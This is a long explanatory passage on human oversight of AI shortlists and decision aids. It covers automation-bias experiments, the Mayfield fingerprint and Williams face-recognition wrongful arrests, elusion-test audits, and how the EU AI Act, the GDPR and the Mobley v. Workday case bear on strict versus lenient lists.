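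In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) later reanalysed data from the original 50 readers. They argued that common assessment methods may miss ways in which a computer aid makes decisions worse. Inside Precision Medicine reports that researchers in Germany and the Netherlands found a similar tendency to favour the machine's suggestions among radiologists reading mammograms with newer AI support.

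If the software had let readers recall patients only for marked areas, they would have caught none of the unmarked cancers. Because they could also recall patients for unmarked areas, they caught 21% of those cancers, or 33% excluding the invisible ones. But readers who never saw the software's output caught a much larger share, so much of the loss in detection came from seeing it.

The same distinction applies to the running example, in which the doctor working alone would know the right diagnosis in 200 of the 500 cases where the list omits it. If a lenient list reduces her success in the same proportion as the software reduced the readers', she will get roughly 90 to 120 of those 200 right. Making the list strict therefore loses only those 90 to 120 correct diagnoses, because she would miss the other 80 to 110 with either list. The lenient list then loses its advantage if she abandons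 the right answer in 1.1% to 1.4% of the cases she would get right with a strict list, rather than the 2.3% calculated earlier.

Defenders of strict lists can fairly use this point against anyone who proposes a lenient list, but not against a critic who would rather have the doctor form her own view first, because the doctor still loses all 200 compared with working alone.

### When rejecting takes more work

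Designers can also leave people free to reject a suggestion but make rejecting it harder. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables and, for each one, judged whether a given figure, such as the company's direct emissions in 2020, was correct. The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves so they could control the errors.

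Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect. The others also had to find the correct figure and type it in. Those with the extra work accepted more of the AI's wrong figures but also rejected fewer of its correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.

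Laziness may not be the only explanation, because someone who has to supply the correct figure must look for it in the table and may discover that the AI was right. The extra work can therefore suppress both correct and mistaken objections.

How much a change in missed errors or false rejections affects accuracy depends on how common errors are. Beck and colleagues scored people on the last seven tables, four of which contained an error. With that mix, accuracy stays the same if the false rejection rate falls by four percentage points for every three points that the missed error rate rises. Suppose a clinic starts requiring a written explanation from doctors who press "none of these", and false rejections fall by four points while missed errors rise by three. In 10,000 cases with 95% coverage, doctors would make 380 fewer false reports, but they would also report 15 fewer missing diagnoses.

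If the number of correct reports were all that mattered, the clinic should require the explanation. But a false report takes a colleague only a few minutes to review, while an unreported lymphoma may do far more harm. The clinic has to decide whether catching one more missing diagnosis is worth reviewing about 25 false reports. It probably is when the list might omit a cancer, and in that case the button should need only one click.

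Beck and colleagues recommend that one group judge whether the AI is right and another correct the cases that the first group flags. In a clinic, the doctor would press a button to report a possible error, and a colleague would work out the diagnosis. The doctor should still be able to suggest a diagnosis, since she may know what the patient said, but this should be optional so that she can report a suspected error even if she does not know what the patient has.

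Even when rejecting a suggestion is easy, people must first notice the error. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions. The participants were not specialists, and trained accountants would presumably have caught more. The experiment also had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions made people miss errors they would otherwise have seen.

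A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve results, and people who saw three wrong figures at the start were no more alert to errors afterwards. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptics caught more of its mistakes, although they also rejected more correct figures. A hospital that wants its overseers to catch errors might therefore gain more by choosing them carefully than by holding them responsible for the outcome, although the effect of a small bonus is a poor guide to how people would respond to the threat of a lawsuit.

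### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In the studies so far, people have mostly trusted the machine too much. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found something different in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. With each X-ray, the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of how likely each finding was, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

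The AI, a model from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own closer by 18.3% of the average distance, but did not become more accurate on average. The AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent, but when it was uncertain, radiologists did worse with its estimate than without it.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. They used a standard model of how people revise their beliefs, which works with odds. A probability of 20%, for instance, is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. In the model,

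log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Here "own odds" are the odds the radiologist would have given without the AI, and "AI evidence" is the factor by which the AI's estimate should change those odds. If someone combined the two perfectly, the weights b and d would both equal 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own judgement.

The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own. Both estimates came from the same X-ray, so the AI's was often based on a shadow that the radiologist had already taken into account. Counting that shadow twice can make her too confident.

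To illustrate how these mistakes combine, suppose the AI's estimate by itself would multiply or divide the odds by 16.

| Situation | Radiologist alone | Ideal use of the AI | With the estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI points to disease because of something she overlooked | 20% | 80% | 38% |
| AI points to disease because of a shadow she has already considered | 20% | 20% | 38% |
| AI points away from disease, wrongly, and she has no way of knowing | 60% | 9% | 41% |

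In both of the first two rows, the radiologist moves from 20% to 38%. That is too little if the AI has found something new, and too much if it has only repeated what she already knew. The same habit can therefore lead one person to under-use the AI in some cases and over-use it in others.

The third row helps to reconcile this experiment with the one on mammograms, because it shows how radiologists can give an AI too little weight on average and still be misled by it in particular cases. The patient has the disease, and the radiologist thought so before she saw the AI's estimate. Although she gives that estimate only about a quarter of the weight it deserves, it lowers her own estimate of the probability of disease below 50%, and she might now send the patient home. Alberdi and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which the software had failed, where giving it any weight makes a reader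 less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues used an ordinary mixture of cases, where giving the AI more weight would usually have helped.

Under-use supports strict lists because a doctor who rejects good suggestions does less harm if she has to choose from a list that is usually right. Over-use also supports them, because forbidding a doctor to go outside a defective list does no extra harm if she would have accepted it anyway. But the strict list does not help her either, and her patient still gets the wrong diagnosis.

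Neither finding supports stopping a doctor from overruling the software when the doctor has information it lacks. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought the radiologists' estimates 4.0% closer to the specialists' opinion, whereas seeing the AI's estimates did not significantly improve the radiologists' own on average. So the radiologists had useful knowledge but had difficulty combining it with the AI's estimates.

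Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment better, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output. The AI did harm when it was uncertain, and a conformal shortlist would tend to be long in those cases. A strict rule restricts the doctor least when the list is long, so it would do little to prevent this harm. It might be better to show no list then, as in selective disclosure. That is a guess, since the radiologists in this experiment saw probabilities instead of lists and could always give any answer.

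### What a different screen might change

In the fingerprint, passport and mammogram studies, professionals saw the machine's output before recording their own judgment. The mammogram readers were told to look at the films first, but they recorded their decisions on printouts that already carried the software's marks. In the shape-counting study, people had to give their own answer first, and they mostly kept a right answer that the AI left out. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the poor results with unmarked cancers may be partly due to the order of these steps, which a hospital can change.

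The experts and the software also both worked mainly from images. Passport officers could not question the applicant, and mammogram readers could not examine the patient. Only the radiologist experiment gave people information that the software lacked, in the form of clinical histories. The other studies therefore can't show how well professionals use their freedom to reject suggestions when they have such information, which is the best reason to reject one.

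The controlled comparison of strict and lenient lists is also limited because it used paid volunteers and tested only one lenient design. None of these studies compares the two kinds of list among working professionals. Nor do any test whether experts who are free to reject the machine's suggestions do better if they record their own diagnosis first, can reject the list with one click, or can ask for the next ten candidates.

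A hospital could run such a test with past cases whose diagnoses it has since confirmed. It would leave the right diagnosis off about one list in twenty, give some doctors a strict list and others one of these freer designs, and show both groups what patients had said as well as their photographs. Besides overall accuracy, it should measure how often doctors reported that the right diagnosis was missing, how often they entered it correctly, and how often they rejected a list that contained it.

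## How missing answers come to light in real casework

Researchers who test doctors on past cases know which lists lack the right answer because they removed it. In ordinary casework nobody knows, so a wrong choice from such a list can go unnoticed indefinitely. Two wrongful arrests that began with a computer search show how checks can miss these errors. Lawyers who use software to sift documents have a way of looking for them that a clinic could copy.

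### The Madrid fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a van near one of the stations and sent images of the fingerprints on the bag to other countries through Interpol. The FBI matched one print to Brandon Mayfield, the innocent lawyer mentioned earlier. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the U.S. Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, is the fullest account of the mistake.

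An FBI examiner marked seven features of the print, such as places where a ridge ends or splits. Software searched databases covering more than 47 million people for similar patterns and returned up to 20 candidates from each. Mayfield was on the list from the criminal file because police had taken his fingerprints when he was a teenager. He ranked fourth, so the examiner did not simply favour the top of the list, as some of those tested by Dror and colleagues did. According to the Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, a chapter of the same report, the examiner stopped comparing candidates once he had decided on a match, which was the laboratory's normal practice.

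The print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whose fingerprints were not in the FBI's database, so he could not have been on the list, however long it was. But the examiner was free to reject every candidate on it. He had already done so with the candidates from two other databases, and he found no match for at least seven other prints from Spain. "No match" would have been the right response here too.

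The Spanish police found Daoud in a different way. On 3 April they raided a flat near Madrid, where the suspects blew themselves up. Police found documents with Daoud's name among the remains, and they had his fingerprints on file from an immigration offence. In mid-May their examiners matched his right middle finger to the print on the bag. They told the FBI on 19 May, and a judge released Mayfield the next day, after two weeks in custody.

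### Checks that started from Mayfield

Several experts had checked the FBI's match by then. A second examiner verified it, knowing that a colleague had already identified Mayfield. A unit chief reviewed their work and agreed, but later admitted that his high regard for both examiners had biased him. On the day the Spanish police named Daoud, a court-appointed expert chosen by Mayfield's lawyers testified that the print was Mayfield's.

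All these people compared the print from Madrid with Mayfield's to decide whether the two matched. They could at best have ruled Mayfield out, and neither result could have led them to Daoud.

The print was difficult to judge because ten of its features fitted both Mayfield's and Daoud's fingers reasonably well. The Office of the Inspector General found that the first examiner then reasoned backward, reading details of Mayfield's finger into blurred parts of the print. After seeing Mayfield's fingerprint, he changed his interpretation of five of the seven features he had marked for the search, although four of those five had been right the first time. He eventually cited 15 points of similarity, five of which corresponded to nothing on Daoud's finger.

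Investigators could show this only because the software had saved his original seven marks. That is a good reason to have experts record a judgement before they see any candidates, as the human-first designs do.

Some people at the FBI noticed problems. The upper left part of the print matched nothing on Mayfield's finger, and the unit chief said this area gave him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted the first examiner's explanation that it came from a separate touch. Two other colleagues looked informally and also saw differences, but neither had time for a full comparison, and one recalled only that he might have mentioned his concerns in passing. The laboratory did not require anyone to write down such differences, so these doubts had no effect.

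A check that starts from the chosen candidate can still catch an error. Spanish examiners compared the same two prints and reported a negative result on 13 April. Two days later, before finding out the reason for the disagreement, the FBI Laboratory declared itself "absolutely confident" in its match to Mayfield. The FBI arrested him three weeks after that. A better match, rather than the Spanish result, led to his release.

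### Why a large database produces convincing mistakes

The Office of the Inspector General concluded that the similarity between the two men's fingerprints was a major cause of the error, and that computer searches make such similarities more likely. The software looks for the source of a print, but it also finds the closest prints from other people. If the source is missing from the database, the examiner sees only other people's prints.

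Suppose, for illustration, that one unrelated finger in 10 million would resemble the Madrid print as closely as Mayfield's did. If the police had found a suspect through a witness or a phone record, such a resemblance would be strong evidence. But the FBI's databases held about 470 million prints, so a software search of all of them should turn up about 47 that look this similar by chance. A resemblance found that way is therefore much weaker evidence.

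One fingerprint expert told investigators that he had seen 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one involved candidates from a computer search. His account suggests that examiners should be more suspicious of a candidate from a search than of a suspect identified through other evidence. It doesn't give an error rate, because nobody counted the correct identifications from such searches.

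### Blind verification

In blind verification, the second examiner does not know what the first one concluded. It is unclear whether this would have saved Mayfield. The Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence that the FBI's verification procedure had caused the error. The second examiner declined to be interviewed and left no notes on his reasoning, but colleagues described him as someone who would not just defer to another examiner. The court-appointed expert, who had no FBI colleagues to please, made the same mistake, although he too knew the FBI's conclusion.

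The investigators still thought the procedure needed to change. The unit chief had not had to resolve any disputed verifications since taking the job in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. This may have been because first examiners were very careful, or because second examiners were too ready to agree.

If a laboratory sends only matches for verification, the second examiner can guess what the first one found, even if that result is hidden. An FBI review team therefore proposed giving the verifier a decoy pair of prints along with the real pair for one identification in each laboratory report. In up to 10% of these packages, the prints would be difficult ones that nobody had matched.

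The Office of the Inspector General supported the idea but pointed out that, in a report with several identifications, the verifier could tell which check was blind and might take less care with the rest. The investigators preferred to insert non-matching pairs into a small share of all verifications, and to stop the first examiner from choosing them. One of their consultants warned that convincing decoys would be hard to find, because prints from different people are rarely as similar as Mayfield's and Daoud's.

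They also recommended that examiners record what they see in a print before comparing it closely with a candidate's. If a database search had linked someone to a crime through a single print, the FBI should consider a second independent verification. If a verifier refused to confirm a match, they suggested that new examiners could start the examination again, because a supervisor settling the dispute might talk the verifier into agreeing.

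Laboratories can also use decoys to measure how well their verifiers check. If a laboratory includes 200 pairs that do not match and its verifiers accept eight of them, they wrongly accept about 4% of such pairs. A hospital could likewise mix test cases that have defective lists into its doctors' ordinary work.

A clinic can also make its checks more independent than a fingerprint laboratory can. An examiner can only tell whose finger left a print by comparing it with another print, so even a blind verifier has to start from a candidate. But a doctor can suggest a diagnosis from a photograph and the patient's notes, without a list. If the clinic asks a colleague what the patient has, without mentioning psoriasis, she may think of lymphoma.

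### A line-up built on a computer search

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home for stealing watches from a shop. He spent about 30 hours in jail for a crime he had not committed. The details below are allegations from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in his lawsuit, which the city later settled without admitting liability.

The police had a blurry security-camera image in which a hat partly hid the thief's face. They sent it to the state police for a face-recognition search. Such a search compares the image with a collection that often contains millions of photographs (King, 2024, *Expert Report of Dr. Michael C King*), and it typically produces a ranked list of possible matches. The state police passed on only Williams's name, without the other candidates or the software's confidence score. The matching photograph came from an expired driving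 licence. His current licence photograph was also on file, but the search did not identify it as a likely match.

A detective put the current photograph in a line-up with five others. He showed the line-up to a security consultant who had not been in the shop and had only watched the same video. She already knew that face recognition had produced a match, and she had a still from the video beside her while she chose. She picked Williams, and the detective requested a warrant the same day.

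The complaint does not identify the thief, so it is unclear whether his photograph was in the database. A line-up usually has one suspect and several "fillers", people who are not suspected of the crime. If the search did not find the thief, he won't be in a line-up built from its result. A witness who picks a filler has made an obvious mistake, but one who picks the innocent suspect seems to confirm the software's result.

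The witness is also likely to pick the suspect, because the software chose him for his resemblance to the thief. Suppose the suspect is guilty in 60 of 100 line-ups, and witnesses pick him in 36 of those 60. In the other 40, the suspect is innocent and each witness picks someone. If he looks no more like the thief than the fillers do, about seven witnesses will pick him, so about one in six of all the suspects picked will be innocent. If the resemblance leads half of the 40 witnesses to pick him, more than one in three will be innocent. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls a line-up based only on a face-recognition lead "rigged".

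The line-up added even less in Williams's case, because the consultant had no memory of the thief. She had worked from the same poor video as the software, so her agreement with its match was hardly independent evidence.

### What the settlement changed

The journalist White reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024) that Detroit agreed in June 2024 to pay Williams $300,000. The new police rules are in the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), which lets the court enforce the settlement for four years.

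Police must now have independent, reliable evidence against a suspect, beyond a face-recognition lead, before they hold a line-up. Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view the line-up. The officer who runs it must not know which person is the suspect, and the photographs must not come from a face-recognition search. Even if the witness picks the suspect, police need further independent evidence before they can make an arrest.

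Every report of a lead must also warn that a result "will always be false when the suspect does not have a photo" in the database. It must state how many other photographs of the same person the database holds and when they were taken. Police must attach the report to any request for a warrant. According to the complaint, the detective knew about Williams's newer photograph but did not tell the magistrate that the search had failed to pick it out.

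The demand for independent evidence is probably the most useful of these rules, because it makes police look beyond what the search returned. Extra sign-offs may help less, because the reviewers start from the candidate already chosen, as the FBI's reviewers did with Mayfield. Detroit police told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that the policy they adopted after the arrest included "three independent sign offs". Under the settlement, a second examiner and a supervisor have to corroborate the lead that the first examiner found.

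The police also agreed to audit cases since 2017 in which a face-recognition lead was followed by an arrest or a warrant. If they find one with no independent evidence, they must tell the prosecutor. The audit could uncover other people in Williams's position, but it will not show how often the culprit is missing from the search results. To find that out, someone has to examine cases that the software did not flag.

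### Sampling what the software discarded

Lawyers face this problem when a lawsuit requires one side to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions. Software scores each document for relevance, and the lawyers set aside those with low scores. To check for missed documents, they read a random sample of the ones they set aside. This is called an elusion test, and the share of relevant documents in the sample is the elusion rate.

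*Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, a Virginia case about aircraft hangars that collapsed under snow, shows that software can miss many relevant documents even when the elusion rate is low. The software classed about 173,000 documents as relevant and discarded about 1.1 million. Samples suggested that 80% of the first group were relevant, as were 2.9% of the discarded documents (the elusion rate). These figures imply that the software found about 138,000 relevant documents and missed about 32,000, or almost one in five.

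The people who read the sample should not know which pile a document came from, or they may expect discarded documents to be irrelevant. A 2018 order in the *Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a price-fixing case, called for mixing 2,000 documents that the software had excluded with 1,000 that human reviewers had already classified, without telling the lawyer checking them which were which. The FBI's decoys serve the same purpose.

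Sometimes a sample contains no misses at all. This does not prove that there are none in the pile, but it does limit how many there are likely to be. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding no misses in n randomly chosen items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a sample of 300 discarded items contains no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, a sample with no misses would turn up less than one time in twenty. At that limit, there could still be about 11,000 misses among 1.1 million discarded documents.

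By the same arithmetic, a small review can establish little. After the Mayfield error, the FBI had different examiners, who did not know the original results, recheck 16 earlier identifications, all from database searches with digital images. They confirmed all 16 and identified three more prints from the same submissions. But even a random sample of 16 with no errors would be compatible with an error rate of up to 17%. These 16 were not random, and the Office of the Inspector General criticised the choice because digital images had not caused the Mayfield error. It suggested looking at cases in which a search had linked a suspect to a crime through a single print, as in Mayfield's case.

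### A random audit of shortlists

A clinic that uses strict shortlists could run a version of the elusion test by letting doctors diagnose a random sample of patients without a list. The software would still produce and save a list for each of these patients, but the doctor wouldn't see it. Once the clinic has confirmed what a patient has, it can check whether the doctor's diagnosis was right and whether the list included the correct one.

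In the running example, the doctor alone would be right in 200 of the 500 cases in which the list omits the right answer, so the list blocks a correct diagnosis in 2% of all cases. If the clinic audits 500 of its 10,000 patients, it should expect these results:

| | Right answer on the hidden list | Right answer missing |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right without a list | 370 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong without a list | 105 | 15 |

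The ten cases in the top right are the ones that critics of strict lists worry about. The actual count may differ by chance. If the clinic finds exactly ten, the 95% range for the true rate of blocked diagnoses is about 1% to 3.6%. If it finds none, the upper limit is 0.6% (3/500). The count does not include cases where doctors would lose the right answer because they were drawn to a wrong item on the list.

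The audit also tests whether coverage has fallen. At 95% coverage, about 25 of the 500 hidden lists should lack the right answer. At 89%, about 55 would, and the clinic would have little doubt that something had changed. A record of forced choices would still show 100% coverage because of the feedback trap. However, if the clinic spreads the audit over a year, it will check only about ten patients a week, so it could take a couple of months to notice a sudden drop.

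Doctors in the example are right in 85.5% of cases with the list and 76% without it, so withholding it for 500 patients would lead to about 48 more errors. The audit requires only the doctor's first answer, so the clinic can avoid most of this harm by showing her the list after she has recorded her own diagnosis and letting her reconsider.

The clinic must select patients for audit at random for the arithmetic to work. If doctors choose them, they will pick the ones they already have doubts about, and the clinic will learn little about misses that nobody suspects. The software should not choose them either, since it would leave out the cases where it is confidently wrong, which matter most.

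### Rare conditions and answers that stay hidden

An audit of 500 patients is much less informative about small groups. In the earlier example, one patient in ten had a rare condition, and the lists contained the right answer for only 68% of those patients. The audit would include about 50 of them, and about 16 of their lists would lack the right answer, which is enough to reveal a serious problem. But if the clinic had fixed the problem and found no misses among the 50, the upper limit on the miss rate would still be 6%.

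The miss rate for a single disease is even harder to measure. Suppose that 20 patients in 10,000 have lymphoma of the skin. The audit would include about one of them. To show that lists omit lymphoma for no more than 5% of the patients who have it, the clinic would need to check about 60 of these patients and find no omissions. It would have to audit around 30,000 patients to reach 60.

An easier way to study a rare disease is for the clinic to save every list and, whenever a biopsy confirms lymphoma, check whether the patient's list included it. The study can then use all 20 patients. But a doctor who sees lymphoma on the list is more likely to order a biopsy, so the confirmed cases will tend to be those in which the list was right, and the lists will look more accurate than they are.

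Both methods depend on somebody eventually learning the right answer. The doctor knows ten of the 25 missing answers in the random audit. The other 15 come to light only through later events, such as a treatment that fails or a biopsy that another doctor orders. If five never do, the clinic will count 20 misses and put its coverage at 96%.

Lawyers have an easier task because they can usually tell whether a document is relevant by reading it. A photograph of an early lymphoma may not contain enough information for anyone to recognise it. The FBI was in a similar position with the Madrid print. Nothing in its files could have led it to Daoud, and Mayfield was released because of papers that Spanish police found in a bombed flat. A clinic could search more actively by taking biopsies from a random sample of patients whom everyone believes to have psoriasis. That would uncover some missed lymphomas,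 but performing a surgical procedure on so many people mainly to audit the software would be hard to justify.

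## What the law requires and who answers for the error

If a missed lymphoma is discovered, the patient will want to know whether the clinic was allowed to restrict its doctor to a shortlist, and who is responsible for the diagnosis. None of the laws discussed below mentions shortlists, so the answers have to come from rules on human oversight, automated decisions and discrimination, which legislators wrote with other systems in mind.

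### Does choosing from a list count as oversight?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies most of its duties only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it belongs to certain kinds of product that EU safety law already covers, or if its developers intend it for one of eight sensitive areas, such as education or the administration of justice (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). A tool that diagnoses skin conditions would probably count as a medical device and therefore as high-risk.

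Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. Its current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to supply a high-risk system in a form that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware that people tend to rely on machines too much. Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, and to decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

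Whether a strict shortlist meets this last requirement depends on what counts as the output. If the output is the AI's top answer, eczema, the doctor can override it by choosing psoriasis. If it is the whole list, she cannot disregard it, because every diagnosis she can enter is on it. The second reading fits the Act better. The Act's definition of an AI system, which Gardhouse and colleagues quote, gives predictions, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs, and this software presents the doctor with a list.

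Defenders of strict lists could argue that these lists serve the purpose of Article 14, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the running example, the doctor makes 1,450 errors with the strict list and 2,400 alone. Volunteers in the image-labelling experiment did better with strict lists than with lenient ones. Defenders could say that if the power to override leads to more wrong diagnoses, granting it is neither appropriate nor proportionate.

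This is a serious argument, but it probably relies on too broad a reading of "proportionate". The word more naturally limits how elaborate an override has to be than whether there has to be one. The argument would also need evidence that doctors, and not just paid volunteers, do worse when they can choose options outside the shortlist, and nobody has produced that yet.

An off switch would satisfy the article if the doctor could use it for any patient. The designers' footnote allows the switch only for "extreme circumstances", which is narrower than the article's "any particular situation".

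It is less clear whether a "none of these" button is enough. The article joins "disregard, override or reverse" with "or", so the doctor may only need to be able to refuse the list, even if she can't enter lymphoma herself. If she presses the button and the patient goes to a colleague who can enter any diagnosis, she has disregarded the list, although it remains strict for her. If the colleague must pick from the same three conditions, neither doctor can enter lymphoma.

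A hospital might also comply with Article 14 by holding its doctors to strict lists and appointing a senior dermatologist as overseer, with the power to enter any diagnosis. The article protects the powers of the people assigned to oversight, but it does not require them to be the people who choose from the lists. The doctors would still need a button to refer patients to her, because she could not correct the diagnosis of a patient she never heard about.

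These requirements concern what overseers are able to do, so a system can meet them even if overseers rarely do it. In Babbar and colleagues' experiment, for example, people mostly kept to the list even when every answer on it was wrong. One practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". The duty to explain a system's limits may help more than the power to override it. Unlike the mammogram readers, a doctor who knows that coverage is only 68% for rare conditions has a reason to doubt particular lists.

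Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems, such as face recognition, that identify people remotely from biometric data. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. That might stop some false matches, but both people start from the candidate that the software found, as the FBI's reviewers did with Mayfield. National or EU law can lift the requirement for police and border control if lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate.

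### A duty that has not started

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review lists employment, credit assessment and law enforcement among the sensitive areas, and medical devices among the regulated products. An employer in the EU that uses software to shortlist applicants therefore has about a year to prepare, and the skin clinic has about twenty months. Until then, courts will have few chances to decide whether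 "output" means the top answer or the list.

### When a score is already a decision

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, makes it less certain that shortlists fall outside Article 22 just because a human makes the final choice. In that case, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether a company that only supplies scores is itself making decisions.

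SCHUFA is a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the predictions to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her her score and outlined its method but would not reveal how it weighted the factors. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

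The court found that all three conditions of Article 22 were met. The word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The scores had significant effects, because the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Producing a score is itself a decision when the score plays "a determining role" in whether someone gets credit.

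The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally do not have that information. Companies could then get around Article 22 by calling the score a preparatory step.

The ruling depends heavily on the finding about how banks behave. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it is less clear that a score is a decision, and a factual finding makes it one. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that having people involved at the banks made no difference because they followed the scores almost every time.

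### Is a strict shortlist a decision?

A patient could argue that a strict list has an even stronger effect than a credit score, because a doctor can never diagnose a condition that is missing from the list, while a bank may still lend to someone with a low score, though it rarely does. If the list has only one item, as most did in the trials by Giacchetta and colleagues, the software has determined the whole diagnosis. The same gap in protection may also exist if an outside company runs the software, since the doctor may have no idea why lymphoma is missing, just as the bank could not explain the score.

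The clinic could reply that a low score pointed only to the refusal of a loan, while a list of three conditions leaves the result open. Eczema, psoriasis and ringworm need different treatments, and the doctor decides which one the patient gets. Most patients don't have any of the several hundred conditions left off the list, so the omission makes no difference to them. If the clinic runs the software itself, it can also answer the patient's questions, which leaves the court less of a gap to close.

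Neither side's argument is clearly stronger for lists of several conditions. The patient's argument seems much stronger for one-item lists. It is also stronger when the list is made up of people, because an applicant left off a strict list of candidates has lost the job whatever the recruiter does next, while a diagnosis left off a list affects only the patients who have that disease.

A lenient list could still fall under Article 22. The banks were free to ignore SCHUFA's scores, but the scores were covered because the banks relied on them strongly. If doctors seldom chose options outside their lists, as the volunteers in those trials seldom did, a court could find that the lists played a determining role. A lenient list could therefore satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which concerns what overseers are able to do, and still be an automated decision under the GDPR if overseers seldom depart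 from it.

If a shortlist counts as a decision under Article 22, the clinic needs a legal basis for it: a contract that makes it necessary, a law that authorises it or the patient's explicit consent. If the decision uses health data, the basis must be explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Patients must also have safeguards, including the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. A second doctor who has to choose from the same list could hardly provide that intervention.

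### Applicants who say software screened them out

The best-known American dispute over this kind of screening is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruitment software, without getting any of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He alleges that Workday's software discriminates by race, age and disability, and that applicants must get past it to advance.

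If that last allegation is true, recruiters were choosing from something like a strict shortlist. Workday denies it and says employers can turn off or ignore its AI features. If Workday is right, the recruiters had at most a lenient list.

A recruiter is also less able than a doctor to notice a mistake. The doctor examines the patient and may think of lymphoma even if it is not on the list. A recruiter who never sees an application has no way to suspect that a good candidate is missing.

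The first major ruling was the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a plausible claim. Judge Rita Lin let part of the case continue:

| Claim or theory | Ruling in July 2024 |
|---|---|
| The software disadvantages some groups, whether or not anyone intended it | Continues |
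| Workday intentionally discriminated by race and age | Dismissed |
| Workday is liable as an agent of the employers | Continues |
| Workday is liable as an employment agency | Dismissed |
| Workday helped employers to break California law | Dismissed, with permission to amend |

The third row matters most for shortlists. US discrimination law applies to employers and their agents, and Lin held that a software company can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional tasks to it, such as rejecting applicants. She considered a hypothetical company that secretly designs its software to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they would not know about it, and apparently nobody else would be liable for it either unless the software company counted as an agent.

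She also explained where this liability stops. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Conformal shortlists fall between the spreadsheet and the software that Mobley describes. They seem closer to the software because the AI's scores determine who or what is left off, although the customer may choose the coverage. Mobley's reasoning applies to discrimination law, however, and does not automatically carry over to medical negligence.

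### Where the case stands

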